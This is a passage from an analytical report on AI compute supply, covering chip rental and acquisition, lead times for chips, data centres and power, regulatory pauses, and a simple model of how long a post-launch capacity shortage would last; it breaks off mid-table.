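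The price of the Google contract is consistent with this. Google is paying $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs, or about $11.50 per GPU per hour, nearly three times April's spot price of $4.08 for a Blackwell chip. The gap may reflect more expensive chips, further price rises, or the extra value of a large cluster.

The *Counting AGIs* reader expected a company with the only AGI to add just a small fraction of the world's compute in its first round of buying. Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 supports that expectation. The deal was very large for Anthropic, but Colossus 1 had less than 2% of the AI computing power operating worldwide at the end of 2025. However, Anthropic did not have a uniquely capable AI, and a company that did might be able to offer much more money.

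### Buying a company that has chips

A developer could also buy or merge with a company that owns chips or has them on long contracts. This would usually be slower than renting, because the companies must agree on a price and regulators may want to review the deal, but nobody could recall the chips on 90 days' notice.

In the closest example from 2026, the buyer was the company with plenty of chips. SpaceX bought Cursor, a maker of AI coding tools with many users. The Cursor and SpaceXAI teams now develop models together, and Epoch AI expects to count their compute as one fleet. The deal suggests that a company with a promising product and too few chips may be bought before it can buy another company.

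Buying a chip owner wouldn't immediately free all of its chips. A developer that bought CoreWeave, for example, would also take on its obligations to customers. Epoch AI believes that Microsoft provided about 45% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026 and OpenAI about 20%, so those two companies would probably still be using most of its chips. The buyer would have to wait for their contracts to end or pay them to end the contracts early.

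Money might not be the obstacle. Zvi notes that Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. But a developer that wants chips within weeks would do better to spend the money on renting them.

### Chips that don't suit the new model

The most capable chips are the most likely to be in use. According to Epoch AI, about 200,000 of the 230,000 GPUs in Colossus 1 are from Nvidia's older Hopper generation, and only 30,000 are Blackwells. Running a very large model on Hoppers requires linking many servers with fast networking and good software to coordinate them.

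A developer can partly avoid the problem by moving its smaller models to the rented Hoppers and running the new model on the newer chips this frees. This works only until all its newer chips are running the new model. After that, the developer needs more chips of the right kind.

Software can be just as restrictive. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so it already had software ready for Colossus 1. A developer whose software runs only on Nvidia chips could not quickly use TPUs. At the end of 2025, Google owned TPUs equivalent to about 3.7 million H100s, almost a fifth of all the AI computing power that chipmakers had sold. OpenAI was using almost all Nvidia chips at the time, though it has since made deals for others.

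Anthropic uses a mix of Nvidia chips, TPUs and Trainium chips, which makes it easier to rent chips but harder to launch a model on all of them at once. Trainium2 chips made up about half of its capacity at the end of 2025, measured by power use. If a new model worked well on Nvidia chips and TPUs but not yet on Trainium, about half of the fleet would have to keep running older models or doing research.

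Some of the chips that run a developer's models are outside its control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude through their own cloud services, which used roughly 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Epoch AI warns that a developer may not be able to move such chips to research. The developer might also be unable to switch them to a new model if the cloud company's customers still want the old one.

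Location matters for a few customers. Anthropic says businesses in finance, healthcare and government increasingly need their data processed in their own region. Spare chips in Memphis could not serve a European bank with that requirement, but they could take over other work from chips in Europe, freeing those chips for the bank.

### One company's gain and everyone's

When Anthropic rented Colossus 1, SpaceX stopped using it. The rental added no chips to the world's supply, so it increased the world's capacity to run AI models only to the extent that SpaceX had been leaving the site idle. SpaceX could spare the chips because it was installing new ones. Even without Colossus 1, it had about 1.1 million H100e available in mid-2026, compared with the 640,000 that SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

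Google rents chips to Anthropic and, since October, has been renting others from SpaceX. Adding up announced deals would therefore count some computing power more than once.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a reference estimate that AI chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. The five developers in the first table had the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s. The rest went to Google's and Meta's other businesses, smaller AI companies, freely available models, and systems for generating images or recommending content, among other uses.

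The next table compares what OpenAI could have gained alone with what the five developers could have gained together. It assumes that each developer was using half of its chips for inference, which is about right for OpenAI but a guess for most of the others.

| Source of extra chips | OpenAI alone | All five together |
|---|---|---|
| Inference fleet at the start | 0.87 million H100e | 3.1 million H100e |
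| Stop all research | 2x | 2x |
| Rent a tenth of everyone else's chips, without stopping research | 2.6x | 1.3x |
| Stop all research and take every other chip in the world | 18x | 5x |

Renting chips could help OpenAI more than stopping its research would, as long as its competitors weren't trying to rent them too. For the five together, renting a tenth of the remaining chips would add only about 30%, and they would have to get those chips from companies that also make money with them. Meta, for example, uses much of its fleet to choose the posts and advertisements people see, which supports a business that brings in over $200 billion a year.

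The last row is a physical limit that no developer could reach in practice. It would also be lower if fewer chips were operating. Epoch AI says the world total would have been about 12 million H100e if new chips took six months to enter service instead of three. The limits would then be about 14x for OpenAI and 4x for the group.

The relevant column depends on the kind of jump. If one developer suddenly has a far better model, its competitors' chips lose some of their value, and the competitors may be willing to rent them out. In the agent boom of early 2026, by contrast, several developers needed more chips at once.

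One company's room to expand by taking over existing chips is also likely to shrink. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the two start with 20% and their compute quadruples each year while the world's total triples, so their share doubles to 40% in about two and a half years. Taking over every other existing chip in the world would increase their combined fleet fivefold at a 20% share, but only 2.5-fold at 40%.

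## How long does it take to add chips, buildings and power?

Once a developer has moved or rented all the chips it can, it has to add new ones. If it already has a finished building with electricity, this takes at least six months, and probably longer in the 2026 market. Building a new site usually takes one to three years, or more if the developer has to wait for a grid connection. A new chip factory takes four or five years.

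### Filling a finished building

A factory prints many AI processors at once on a wafer, a disc of silicon. As a rule of thumb, an advanced wafer spends three months or more in the factory. While TSMC makes the processors, a memory company such as SK Hynix makes their high-bandwidth memory. TSMC then joins processors and stacks of memory into one package, using CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). Other companies mount the tested packages on circuit boards, build the boards into racks and ship them to the data centre.

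In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that buying tens of thousands of GPUs took about half a year. Meta, for example, needed six months to add 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips to a cluster. Six months is probably close to how long suppliers take to make and deliver chips when they have enough capacity to fill the order.

In 2026 chip factories often had no spare capacity. TSMC divides its capacity according to customers' yearly forecasts, so a customer that forecast too little can't simply order more. TSMC turned down requests for extra production from Nvidia and from Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, according to Maruccia's *TSMC struggles to meet surging AI chip demand amid data center boom*. In March SemiAnalysis expected TSMC to fall short of demand for at least two more years, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. Capacity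 was still tight in September, although Amazon's chip unit had obtained a larger share of it, according to Chen's (2026) *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*.

Packaging is easier to expand than wafer production. TSMC can package over 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and aims for 227,000 in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. But chipmaking tools, which used to arrive in three to six months, now take as long as eight. Testing is also slowing down, as Nvidia's Rubin chips could take up to seven times as long to test as its Hopper chips.

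Shortages of cheaper parts can also delay an order. Broadcom has reported shortages of lasers and circuit boards, according to Jacobs in *Broadcom sounds the alarm*. These shortages can delay finished chips even when there is enough silicon, according to EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity*.

A very large chip order may take almost nine months or longer to start arriving. Under the April deal between Anthropic, Google and Broadcom, for example, the first chips were due in 2027.

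Once the racks arrive, workers have to connect them to power, cooling and the network. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre starts operating 150 days after its roof is completed. That period includes fitting out the interior, so a building that already has its power and cooling should take less time.

### Building and powering a new site

Published figures for building a data centre range from 122 days to more than four years, partly because sources use different start and end points. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) puts a typical build at 12 to 18 months, but Lovely's *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (2026) gives 18 to 24 months for the shell alone in most US markets. The gigawatt-scale sites that Epoch AI tracks take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to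 build massive AI data centers* (2026).

A large campus also opens in stages. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* says the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, but they may take much longer to reach full size. In March 2026, builders were laying foundations for OpenAI's 1.4-gigawatt site in Michigan. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* projects that the site will be complete in the last quarter of 2028.

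The fastest well-known case is Colossus 1, the Memphis data centre that Anthropic later rented. In 2024, xAI got over 100,000 H100s running there in 122 days. In a statement quoted by the investment firm BOND, xAI said it had been told to expect 24 months. The 122 days did not include putting up a building, because xAI used a former Electrolux factory.

A new building in New Jersey shows how hard that speed is to match. The developer DataOne planned to deliver its first 50 megawatts to the cloud company Nebius in four months. It took 10 to 11 months, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, which Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) wrote for SemiAnalysis. Late deliveries added two months. The shell went up quickly, but installing the power and cooling equipment took far longer. The analysts still considered this very fast for the industry.

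#### Waiting for electricity

Getting electricity can take longer than constructing the building. The average wait for power in the United States is four years, according to a 2026 report by the property company JLL that Lovely cites. A grid connection takes seven to ten years in several metropolitan areas, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Before connecting a data center, a grid operator has to check that its network can carry the extra load, and may have to build new lines or substations.

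Electrical equipment is also scarce. Most critical electrical items take over a year to arrive, and one transformer component takes three to five years. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric are fully booked for three to four years on their main equipment lines. Large cloud companies therefore order transformers and switchgear well before they start building. Buyers of on-site power systems commonly pay 10–15% in advance to hold a place in the queue.

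A developer can avoid the wait for the grid by generating its own power, but permits and equipment can also cause delays. Oracle and the developer STACK planned to run a campus in New Mexico on gas turbines. They applied for air permits in November 2025. The state was due to decide in April 2026 but postponed the decision to July after receiving about 7,155 comments. The turbines had lead times of several years. In late April the project switched to fuel cells, which pollute less.

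The fuel cells still needed gas, but New Mexico refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and federal regulators then opened a full review of the route. In June, Oracle was still telling investors that it would deliver the campus in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expected 2029. If their forecast is right, a well-funded project will have solved one power problem and then waited about two years for a solution to another.

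### Adding factory capacity

When every suitable factory is full, an extra order can only change who gets the chips. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC may charge customers more for capacity beyond their original allocation, so a developer with a very profitable model could help its supplier outbid TSMC's other customers.

TSMC can make more AI chips without a new factory by making fewer phone chips, though only while it has phone chips left to displace. The Decoder reports a SemiAnalysis estimate that moving a quarter of the smartphone wafers on TSMC's 3-nanometre process would allow about 700,000 more Rubin GPUs. AI's share of that process should rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027, which would give AI over 40% more wafers even if total output stayed the same. The shift could take effect within a few months if there were enough memory and packaging capacity.

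After that, a chipmaker needs more equipment or factories. Upgrading an existing chip factory takes about two years, according to Epoch AI, largely because machines from the Dutch company ASML take 12 to 18 months to arrive. A new leading-edge factory takes four to five years, including the time to get permits and reach full production.

Memory plants take about as long. SK Hynix held a foundation ceremony for its plant in Indiana on 27 August 2026, according to Eastmoney's *SK海力士CEO预计存储芯片短缺将持续至2030年* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The company plans to start volume production there in the third quarter of 2029, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix to start US AI chip output in 2029* (2026). That is about three years after the ceremony and almost five years after the US government finalised its subsidies for the project in December 2024.

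Packaging plants can be quicker to build. SK Hynix planned to build one in Cheongju, South Korea, between April 2026 and the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Group chairman says memory chip shortage will last until 2030*. But the chairman of its parent company said securing more memory wafers takes at least four to five years.

### Which stage sets the total?

The table summarizes these lead times. Some are based on a single case, and the 2025 estimates may be too short for the late-2026 market.

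| Stage | Time | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Wafer processing | 3 months or more | Rule of thumb |
| Whole chip order, including memory, packaging, server assembly and delivery, if suppliers have capacity | About 6 months | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| Very large chip order | Almost 9 months or more | Anthropic, April 2026 |
| Fit-out, installation and networking | About 5 months from a finished roof | Epoch AI, standard assumption |
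| Data centre construction | 12–24 months | Axios, February 2026; Lovely, August 2026 |
| Land purchase to finished data centre | Can exceed 4 years | Knuhtsen and colleagues, June 2026 |
| Air permit for on-site turbines | 5 months planned, 8 after a delay (one case) | Knuhtsen and colleagues, June 2026 |
| Grid connection | 4 years on average, 7–10 in several US metropolitan areas | Lovely, August 2026; Knuhtsen and colleagues, June 2026 |
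| Large power plant | 2–3 years | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| Memory packaging plant | 20 months to 3 years | Tom's Hardware, March 2026; The Korea Times, August 2026 |
| Upgrade of a chip factory | About 2 years | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| New leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years | Epoch AI, 2025 |
| More memory wafers | At least 4–5 years | Tom's Hardware, March 2026 |

Adding up the rows would greatly overstate the total, because a company can order chips, put up a building and arrange power at the same time. It can't install the chips until all three are ready, so roughly:

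Time to service = max(Chip time, Building time, Power time) + Installation time

The next table applies this to four situations. The times are illustrative but mostly within the ranges above. They assume nine months for chips, 18 for a building and two for installation.

| Situation (times in months) | Chips | Building | Power | Installation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished building with power | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 11 |
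| New site with its own power plant | 9 | 18 | 24 | 2 | 26 |
| New site with an average wait for the grid | 9 | 18 | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| New site with its own power plant, and chips from a factory not yet built | 63 | 18 | 24 | 2 | 65 |

In the last row, the chip order takes 63 months because the factory needs 54 months before it can start the nine-month order. Getting the chips four months sooner would cut the first total to seven months but would not change the second or third, because those sites would still be waiting for power.

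A larger order is more likely to need the slower stages. A company can fit a few thousand chips in an existing data centre, but a million chips may need a new campus, and tens of millions may need new factories. Epoch AI estimates that lead times grow by roughly a year for each tenfold increase in the compute a developer buys, but says the effect could be smaller. The record so far is mixed. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, yet the largest sites still open within two years of breaking ground.

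A developer could shorten its capacity lag by keeping a powered building empty and ordering chips when demand jumps, which would cost much less than keeping spare chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes loans of $15.2 billion for 1.43 gigawatts of data centres that Anthropic will use, or about $11 billion per gigawatt. The TPU racks cost up to $34.5 billion for a little over one gigawatt, about three times as much per gigawatt. The loans may not cover the full cost of the buildings, so the ratio could be smaller. Large cloud companies already hold land at several possible sites, but power is so scarce that few would want to leave a finished building empty for long.

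### Memory, Texas and local votes

Three problems that worsened in 2026 could lengthen these lead times: a memory shortage, a pause on grid connections in Texas, and local votes against data centres.

SK Hynix repeated in October 2026 that it expects the memory shortage to last through 2030, according to Ganglani's *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (2026). The company had 58% of the market for high-bandwidth memory early that year, so it is well placed to judge supply. But it also has a reason to predict a long shortage, because customers who fear one are more willing to sign long contracts at high prices. SK Hynix has already committed over half of its 2027 and 2028 capacity in such contracts, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix expects memory shortage to last through 2030* (2026).

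SK Hynix's investment plans suggest that it believes the forecast. It has brought forward the timetable for its new plants in Yongin, South Korea, by 12 years and says even this won't be enough (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years*). It also plans to double its wafer capacity over five years (Techzine, *SK Hynix to double wafer capacity amid AI memory shortage*). That is about 15% a year, far below the 3.4-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimates for the world's inference capacity. If other memory makers grow at a similar pace, AI companies will need to take memory from phones and computers or get more work out of each gigabyte.

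Memory deliveries can still grow during a shortage through 2030, but buyers will want more memory than the industry can make. A developer that needs extra chips in a hurry will therefore have to take memory from another buyer.

In Texas, the main obstacle is permission to connect. On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the grid until they had audited the projects' finances, ownership, and use of power and water. ERCOT, the state's grid operator, then postponed its first study of how much power it could allocate to a group of large projects (TPR, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit*, 2026). Pending requests from more than 1,800 projects totalled 474 gigawatts, about five times the state's record demand of 91 gigawatts (Casper, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, 2026).

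Most of those projects may never be built. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimated in June that 311 of the 410 gigawatts then in the queue were "phantom" demand. If the audit removes such projects, it could eventually shorten the wait for the others. ERCOT aimed to finish the audit by December, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026). That would make the pause about four months long.

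The Texas pause could last longer, because Gina Hinojosa, who won the governor's election in November, has called for an immediate moratorium on data centre projects until the state has stricter rules. Thornton and Ford report in *US midterms* that Democrats in Georgia and Ohio also won after campaigning for tougher oversight. New York had already begun a year-long halt in July. The Texas pause doesn't apply to data centres that generate their own power on site, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. It will therefore probably push more developers towards gas turbines and lengthen the queue for them.

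On 3 November voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits in 40 of them, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Other counts include a few more measures but show the same pattern. Many of the limits apply only above a certain size, typically 25 megawatts, but they would still rule out almost any site built to run a frontier model. WOWO's *Ohio voters reject data center projects in all 18 communities* reports that every Ohio community with a measure on the ballot voted for restrictions, and that campaigners want a statewide ban on data centres above 25 megawatts on the 2027 ballot. More votes were due in Arkansas and North Dakota in December, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

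These votes will probably have little effect on the chips that arrive in 2027, because state law often protects projects that already have approval. They matter more for sites that would have opened in 2028 or later. Developers can move a rejected project to a town more willing to accept it, but they lose time on land and permits, and fewer towns are willing. Sites that already have approval and power should become more valuable.

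### Chips already on the way

A developer's capacity keeps growing while it waits for a new order of chips, because earlier orders are still arriving. If demand jumps in June, the developer can run the new model on chips it ordered the previous year for older models.

Suppose a developer has 100 units of capacity and runs a new model on 20 of them. The developer's existing orders will steadily increase its capacity 3.4-fold over the next year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate of worldwide growth. The last column shows how much capacity the new model could have if it got every new chip.

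| Time since the jump | Total capacity | Newly arrived | Available to the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 months | 136 | 36 | 56 |
| 6 months | 184 | 84 | 104 |
| 12 months | 340 | 240 | 260 |

The new model has almost three times its original capacity after three months and 13 times after a year, without the developer ordering anything extra or taking chips from existing users. But the older models get none of their planned growth. Total capacity also stays at the planned level until new orders arrive, apart from whatever the developer can rent from other companies. If the developer ordered more on the first day and the order took 11 months to arrive, only the last row would be higher.

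Anthropic had several such deliveries on the way in 2026. Amazon was to supply nearly one gigawatt that year, under a deal that could eventually reach 5 gigawatts. Anthropic said in April that this would include "meaningful compute in the next three months". Making the chips and building somewhere to put them takes longer than that, so Amazon must already have had much of this capacity under way. A developer can therefore benefit from capacity that a cloud company had already planned, if the cloud company hasn't promised it to somebody else.

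The Google and Broadcom deal will add about 3.5 gigawatts, according to a Broadcom filing quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Broadcom warned that the amount Anthropic uses will depend on Anthropic's continued commercial success. So a developer's planned deliveries can shrink more easily if its models do badly than they can grow if its models do well.

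Large orders also arrive gradually. According to Epoch AI, investors are paying for Anthropic's TPU racks in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives. If the stages are equal, Anthropic gets roughly 65 megawatts every three to four weeks. The five data centres being built for it belong to several developers, each with its own site and power supply, so they can be built in parallel and a delay at one doesn't hold up the other four.

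Delays are common enough that capacity could fall below plan. In February the data firm Sightline Climate warned that up to half of the world's data centre projects planned for 2026 could be late, Axios reported. Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that such estimates count speculative announcements that nobody should have expected to open in 2026. Over six months, their own forecast had changed by only about 1% for data centres that the large cloud companies were building for themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for rented sites.

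SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts, so it has a reason to criticise its rivals, but its objection is specific. Sightline counted only about 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States, and SemiAnalysis found more than that at the two largest cloud companies alone. SynMax's separate analysis of satellite images is harder to dismiss because it looked at construction sites. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, SynMax found about 40% of US projects due in 2026 at risk of delay, with some large ones likely to be more than three months late. The companies deny that they are behind schedule. In the example above, delaying every delivery by three months would leave the developer with 136 units of capacity after six months instead of 184.

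## How long would a shortage last?

The length of a shortage depends on how far demand exceeds capacity just after the jump, and on how fast capacity then grows relative to demand. The simple model below puts the two together. It is an illustration, not a published forecast, and it uses five numbers:

- *J* is the amount of use people want to make of the new model at its launch price, divided by the amount that the chips first running it can serve.
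- *R* is the factor by which the developer can immediately raise that capacity by taking chips from older models, research or other companies.
- *g* is the yearly growth factor of hardware capacity, which at first depends on chips and buildings ordered before the jump.
- *e* is the yearly growth factor of software efficiency, meaning how much work the same chips can do.
- *d* is the yearly growth factor of demand after the jump.

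After *t* years, the new model's capacity is *R*(*ge*)^*t* and demand is *Jd*^*t*, if one unit is the capacity it started with. The two are equal when

*t* = ln(*J* ÷ *R*) ÷ (ln *g* + ln *e* − ln *d*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If *R* is at least as large as *J*, there is no shortage. If *R* is smaller than *J* and demand grows as fast as *g* times *e* or faster, the shortage never ends.

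### One jump, then level demand

The cases in the table hold demand constant after the jump (*d* = 1) and use Epoch AI's estimate that hardware capacity grows 3.4-fold a year. The cases in which software improves use the estimate of threefold improvement a year from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025).

| Case | *J* | *R* | *e* | Length of shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
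| New chips only | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.9 years |
| With reallocation | 10 | 3 | 1 | 1.0 year |
| With reallocation and better software | 10 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 years |
| The same, after a much larger jump | 100 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 years |

OpenAI could reach an *R* of about 3 by retiring its older models and reassigning half of its research chips, if the new model started on half of the company's inference fleet. A *J* of 10 would be a far larger shock than the one in spring 2026, when Anthropic's revenue run rate was about 80% above its plan.

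The last case has ten times the demand of the third, but the shortage lasts only a year longer. With *g* at 3.4 and *e* at 3, capacity grows 10.2-fold a year, so each tenfold increase in demand adds about one year. Large errors in *J* therefore change the estimated length of the shortage less than one might expect.

Errors in *g* also have a limited effect on the estimate. Epoch AI based its figure of 3.4 on the growth of computing power. Memory bandwidth was growing faster, at 4.1-fold a year, but the slower of the two limits growth in the long run. A November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Publications* gives growth over the past year as 2.6-fold for computing power and 4.6-fold for the capacity to run agents. With those values of *g*, the shortage in the first case would last 2.4 or 1.5 years, respectively, instead of 1.9.

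A single developer's computing power can also grow faster than the world's. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025.

Two of the model's simplifications matter more. One is that the new AI model keeps the same share of the fleet after the initial reallocation. A developer could instead give it every new chip. An AI model that starts on a fifth of the fleet would then reach ten times its original capacity in about ten months, so the first case would last less than half as long.

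The other simplification is the assumption that the reallocated chips keep serving the new model. Suppose that in the third case the developer pauses research to triple the new model's capacity, then resumes it after six months. By then the model can serve 96% of demand. When the chips return to research, it can serve only 32%, and the shortage lasts until almost a year after the jump, as it would have without the pause. Borrowed chips end a shortage early only if the developer keeps them until other capacity has caught up. Anthropic's rental contracts with SpaceXAI carry the risk that it will lose the chips before then.

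### How quickly does software improve?

A developer can get more work out of its chips by running the new model more efficiently, or by replacing it with a smaller model that does the same work.

Lowering numerical precision means storing each weight in fewer bits. Kimi K2.6's trillion weights take up 2,000 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the chips fetch a quarter as much data at 4 bits. The rounding can make the model less accurate, which limits how far a developer can lower the precision.

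Speculative decoding can triple how fast a server rack generates text, according to Epoch AI, but total output at most doubles because the technique doesn't speed up processing of the input.

Speculative decoding and lower-precision weights give mostly one-off gains. Epoch AI thinks most large providers already use speculative decoding, and its estimates of the world's inference capacity already assume 4-bit weights. A developer that launches a model with both in place can't use them again to end the shortage.

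Distillation can further reduce the computation needed per token. The developer records the large model's reasoning and answers on many problems, then trains a smaller model to imitate them. This takes time, and producing the examples uses some of the same scarce chips, but the smaller model can then take over much of the work.

Developers can also train models to reach an answer in fewer tokens. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives an example from FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of them. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million tokens to do as well. Each of its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year.

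#### Four estimates of falling prices

Developers rarely publish what it costs them to run a model, so most evidence on efficiency comes from prices. The estimates differ enormously.

| Estimate | What it measures | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, price per token | Cheapest price per token for a model that reaches a given benchmark score | April 2023 to March 2025 | 9x to 900x |
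| Epoch AI, price per task | Cheapest way to reach a given level of performance, counting all tokens used | Since 2023 | 13x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a whole benchmark, at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5x to 10x |
| Zhu | List price per token across all models on sale, at a given capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.7x (95% interval 1.1x to 2.4x) |

The first range, from a summary of Epoch AI's findings, is wide because the fall in price depends heavily on the benchmark and score. It also doesn't account for how many tokens a model uses, so a reasoning model that thinks for 10,000 tokens before answering looks as cheap as one that answers in 100 if both have the same price per token. Epoch AI's own staff have since called these data less than ideal, both for that reason and because developers may have tuned their models to the benchmarks.

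Estimates of the fall in cost are lower when they count the tokens each model uses. Epoch AI put the fall at 13x a year in September 2026. Gundlach and colleagues at MIT's FutureTech group multiplied the tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest prices available at the time. Among the best-value models, the cost of a given score fell 5.3x a year on graduate-level science questions and 11.7x on competition mathematics. For software engineering they estimated 4.7x, but from only 13 data points, and the uncertainty range included no fall at all.

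The lowest estimate comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study based on 21,024 list prices and a capability score built from many benchmarks. Zhu estimates how price varies with capability among the models on sale, then how the price of a given capability changes from month to month. That price fell by about 40% a year. Nearly all of the fall came from the release of better models at about the same price as existing ones, because developers seldom cut the price of a model already on sale. Depending on how Zhu handled errors in the capability score and whether he left out six suspect benchmarks, the price fell by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4 a year.

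The first version of the study, from August 2026, also reported that the price of a completed task had fallen. That price would be a better guide to efficiency, since customers want finished work and not tokens. But Zhu withdrew the result in November because he had only one measurement of how many tokens each model used, from the summer of 2026, and had applied it to all the earlier months. None of his revised estimates show whether the price rose or fell.

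The studies disagree partly because they track different prices. The price of the cheapest model that passes a test can fall 90% in a day when one good small model appears, while the average price across hundreds of models barely moves. But that can't explain the whole disagreement, because even the cheapest capable models in Zhu's data fell in price by only about 1.6x to 2.3x a year. Zhu's data also cover a later period, so the decline may have slowed.

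#### From prices to efficiency

A price can fall without any gain in efficiency. The seller may accept a lower profit, face a new competitor or subsidise the price to win customers. And if chips are scarce, the price can stay high while the software gets much better.

Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They looked only at models that anyone can download and run, since competition among hosts should keep their prices close to cost. For those models, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 4.6x a year on science questions and 4.7x on mathematics. They then divided by 1.43 to remove the effect of computing power getting cheaper by about 30% a year. The results, 3.2x and 3.3x, are the source of the threefold figure for *e*.

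The second step is needed here too, because *g* already includes the growth in hardware, and using the full fall in prices for *e* would count some of that growth twice.

Threefold is a rough estimate. The 90% intervals run from about 1.5x to 7x or 8x, and when the researchers included all downloadable models instead of just the best-value ones, the gain on science questions disappeared. But the gains could be larger for a new model. The cost of achieving the highest scores on the science benchmark fell 31x a year, compared with 1.7x for the lowest, perhaps because developers work hardest on making their models' newest abilities cheaper.

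For the third case in the table, an *e* of 1.5 gives a shortage of about nine months, and an *e* of 7 gives about four and a half. Without any software gains, the shortage would last a year. So for a one-off tenfold jump, the dispute over prices changes the estimate by a few months.

### Models that think for longer

The computation needed for one task can also rise. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have made models more capable partly by having them write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, points out that this reduces the number of copies that can run. If a model needs a hundred times as much computation per task as an equally capable model that doesn't reason at length, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, and Amodei's "millions" would become tens of thousands.

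Ord notes that there could also be as many copies as before, each running a hundred times slower. They would finish about the same amount of work per day either way.

An earlier version of his argument, which Forethought published in February 2025, includes a rule of thumb for how much extra computation a developer might need:

Effective gain = Gain from pre-training + 0.7 × Gain from inference

The formula treats a tenfold increase in computation per task as equivalent to about five times (10^0.7) as much pre-training, the main stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. A developer relying on longer reasoning alone would therefore need about 27 times (10^(1/0.7)) the computation per task to match a model with ten times the pre-training, and about 720 times to match one with a hundred times the pre-training. Ord warns against relying on this formula too heavily, since longer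 reasoning helps much more with some tasks than others.

In the duration model, a rise in computation per task increases *J*. If people still want the same number of tasks done, a hundredfold rise makes *J* a hundred times larger. At *g* = 3.4 and *e* = 3, this adds two years to the shortage, extending the six-month case to two and a half years.

But people may want fewer tasks done once each one costs a hundred times as much. Ord thinks the first AI systems to match human workers could cost more than the workers do. Few customers would then pay enough to cover the cost, so few copies would run even if chips were plentiful and nobody was waiting for access. The capacity-lag argument, by contrast, predicts unmet demand.

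In its response to Ord's work, Epoch AI accepts that longer reasoning is expensive at first but doubts that it stays expensive. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls very roughly 5x to 10x a year. In its example, at the faster rate, a complex piece of software that cost $50,000 to produce with the first AI able to do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. That decline would offset a hundredfold rise in cost within two years. Epoch AI also cautions that very small models may never be good agents and that distilled models tend to look better on benchmarks than they are in practice.

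The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues partly supports both sides. The cost of getting the best available score rose 3x to 18x a year, so developers were putting much of their efficiency gains into more expensive models. But more spending per question explains only some of the progress. The best scores on science questions improved 48% faster than they would have at a constant cost, compared with only 12–14% faster for mathematics and software engineering.

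This also means a shortage can end for a given capability but continue for the newest model. A year after a jump, a smaller model might do everything the original could with a third of the computation. If customers have moved on to a successor that needs three times as much computation per task as the smaller model, the developer's chips are as busy as before. Anthropic's plan limits on Fable models, which lasted through two successors, may partly reflect this.

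### If demand keeps growing

The calculation so far assumes that demand jumps once and then stays level, which is unlikely for a useful new product. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens Google processes was growing about tenfold a year, as was the newsletter Exponential View's estimate of the total for all providers. With *d* = 10 and *e* = 3, demand grows tenfold a year and supply 10.2-fold. If demand starts at 3.33 times capacity, it is still 3.27 times capacity a year later.

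The next table shows how strongly the length of the shortage depends on *d*, with *J* = 10, *R* = 3, *g* = 3.4 and *e* = 3.

| Growth in demand per year | Length of shortage |
|---|---|
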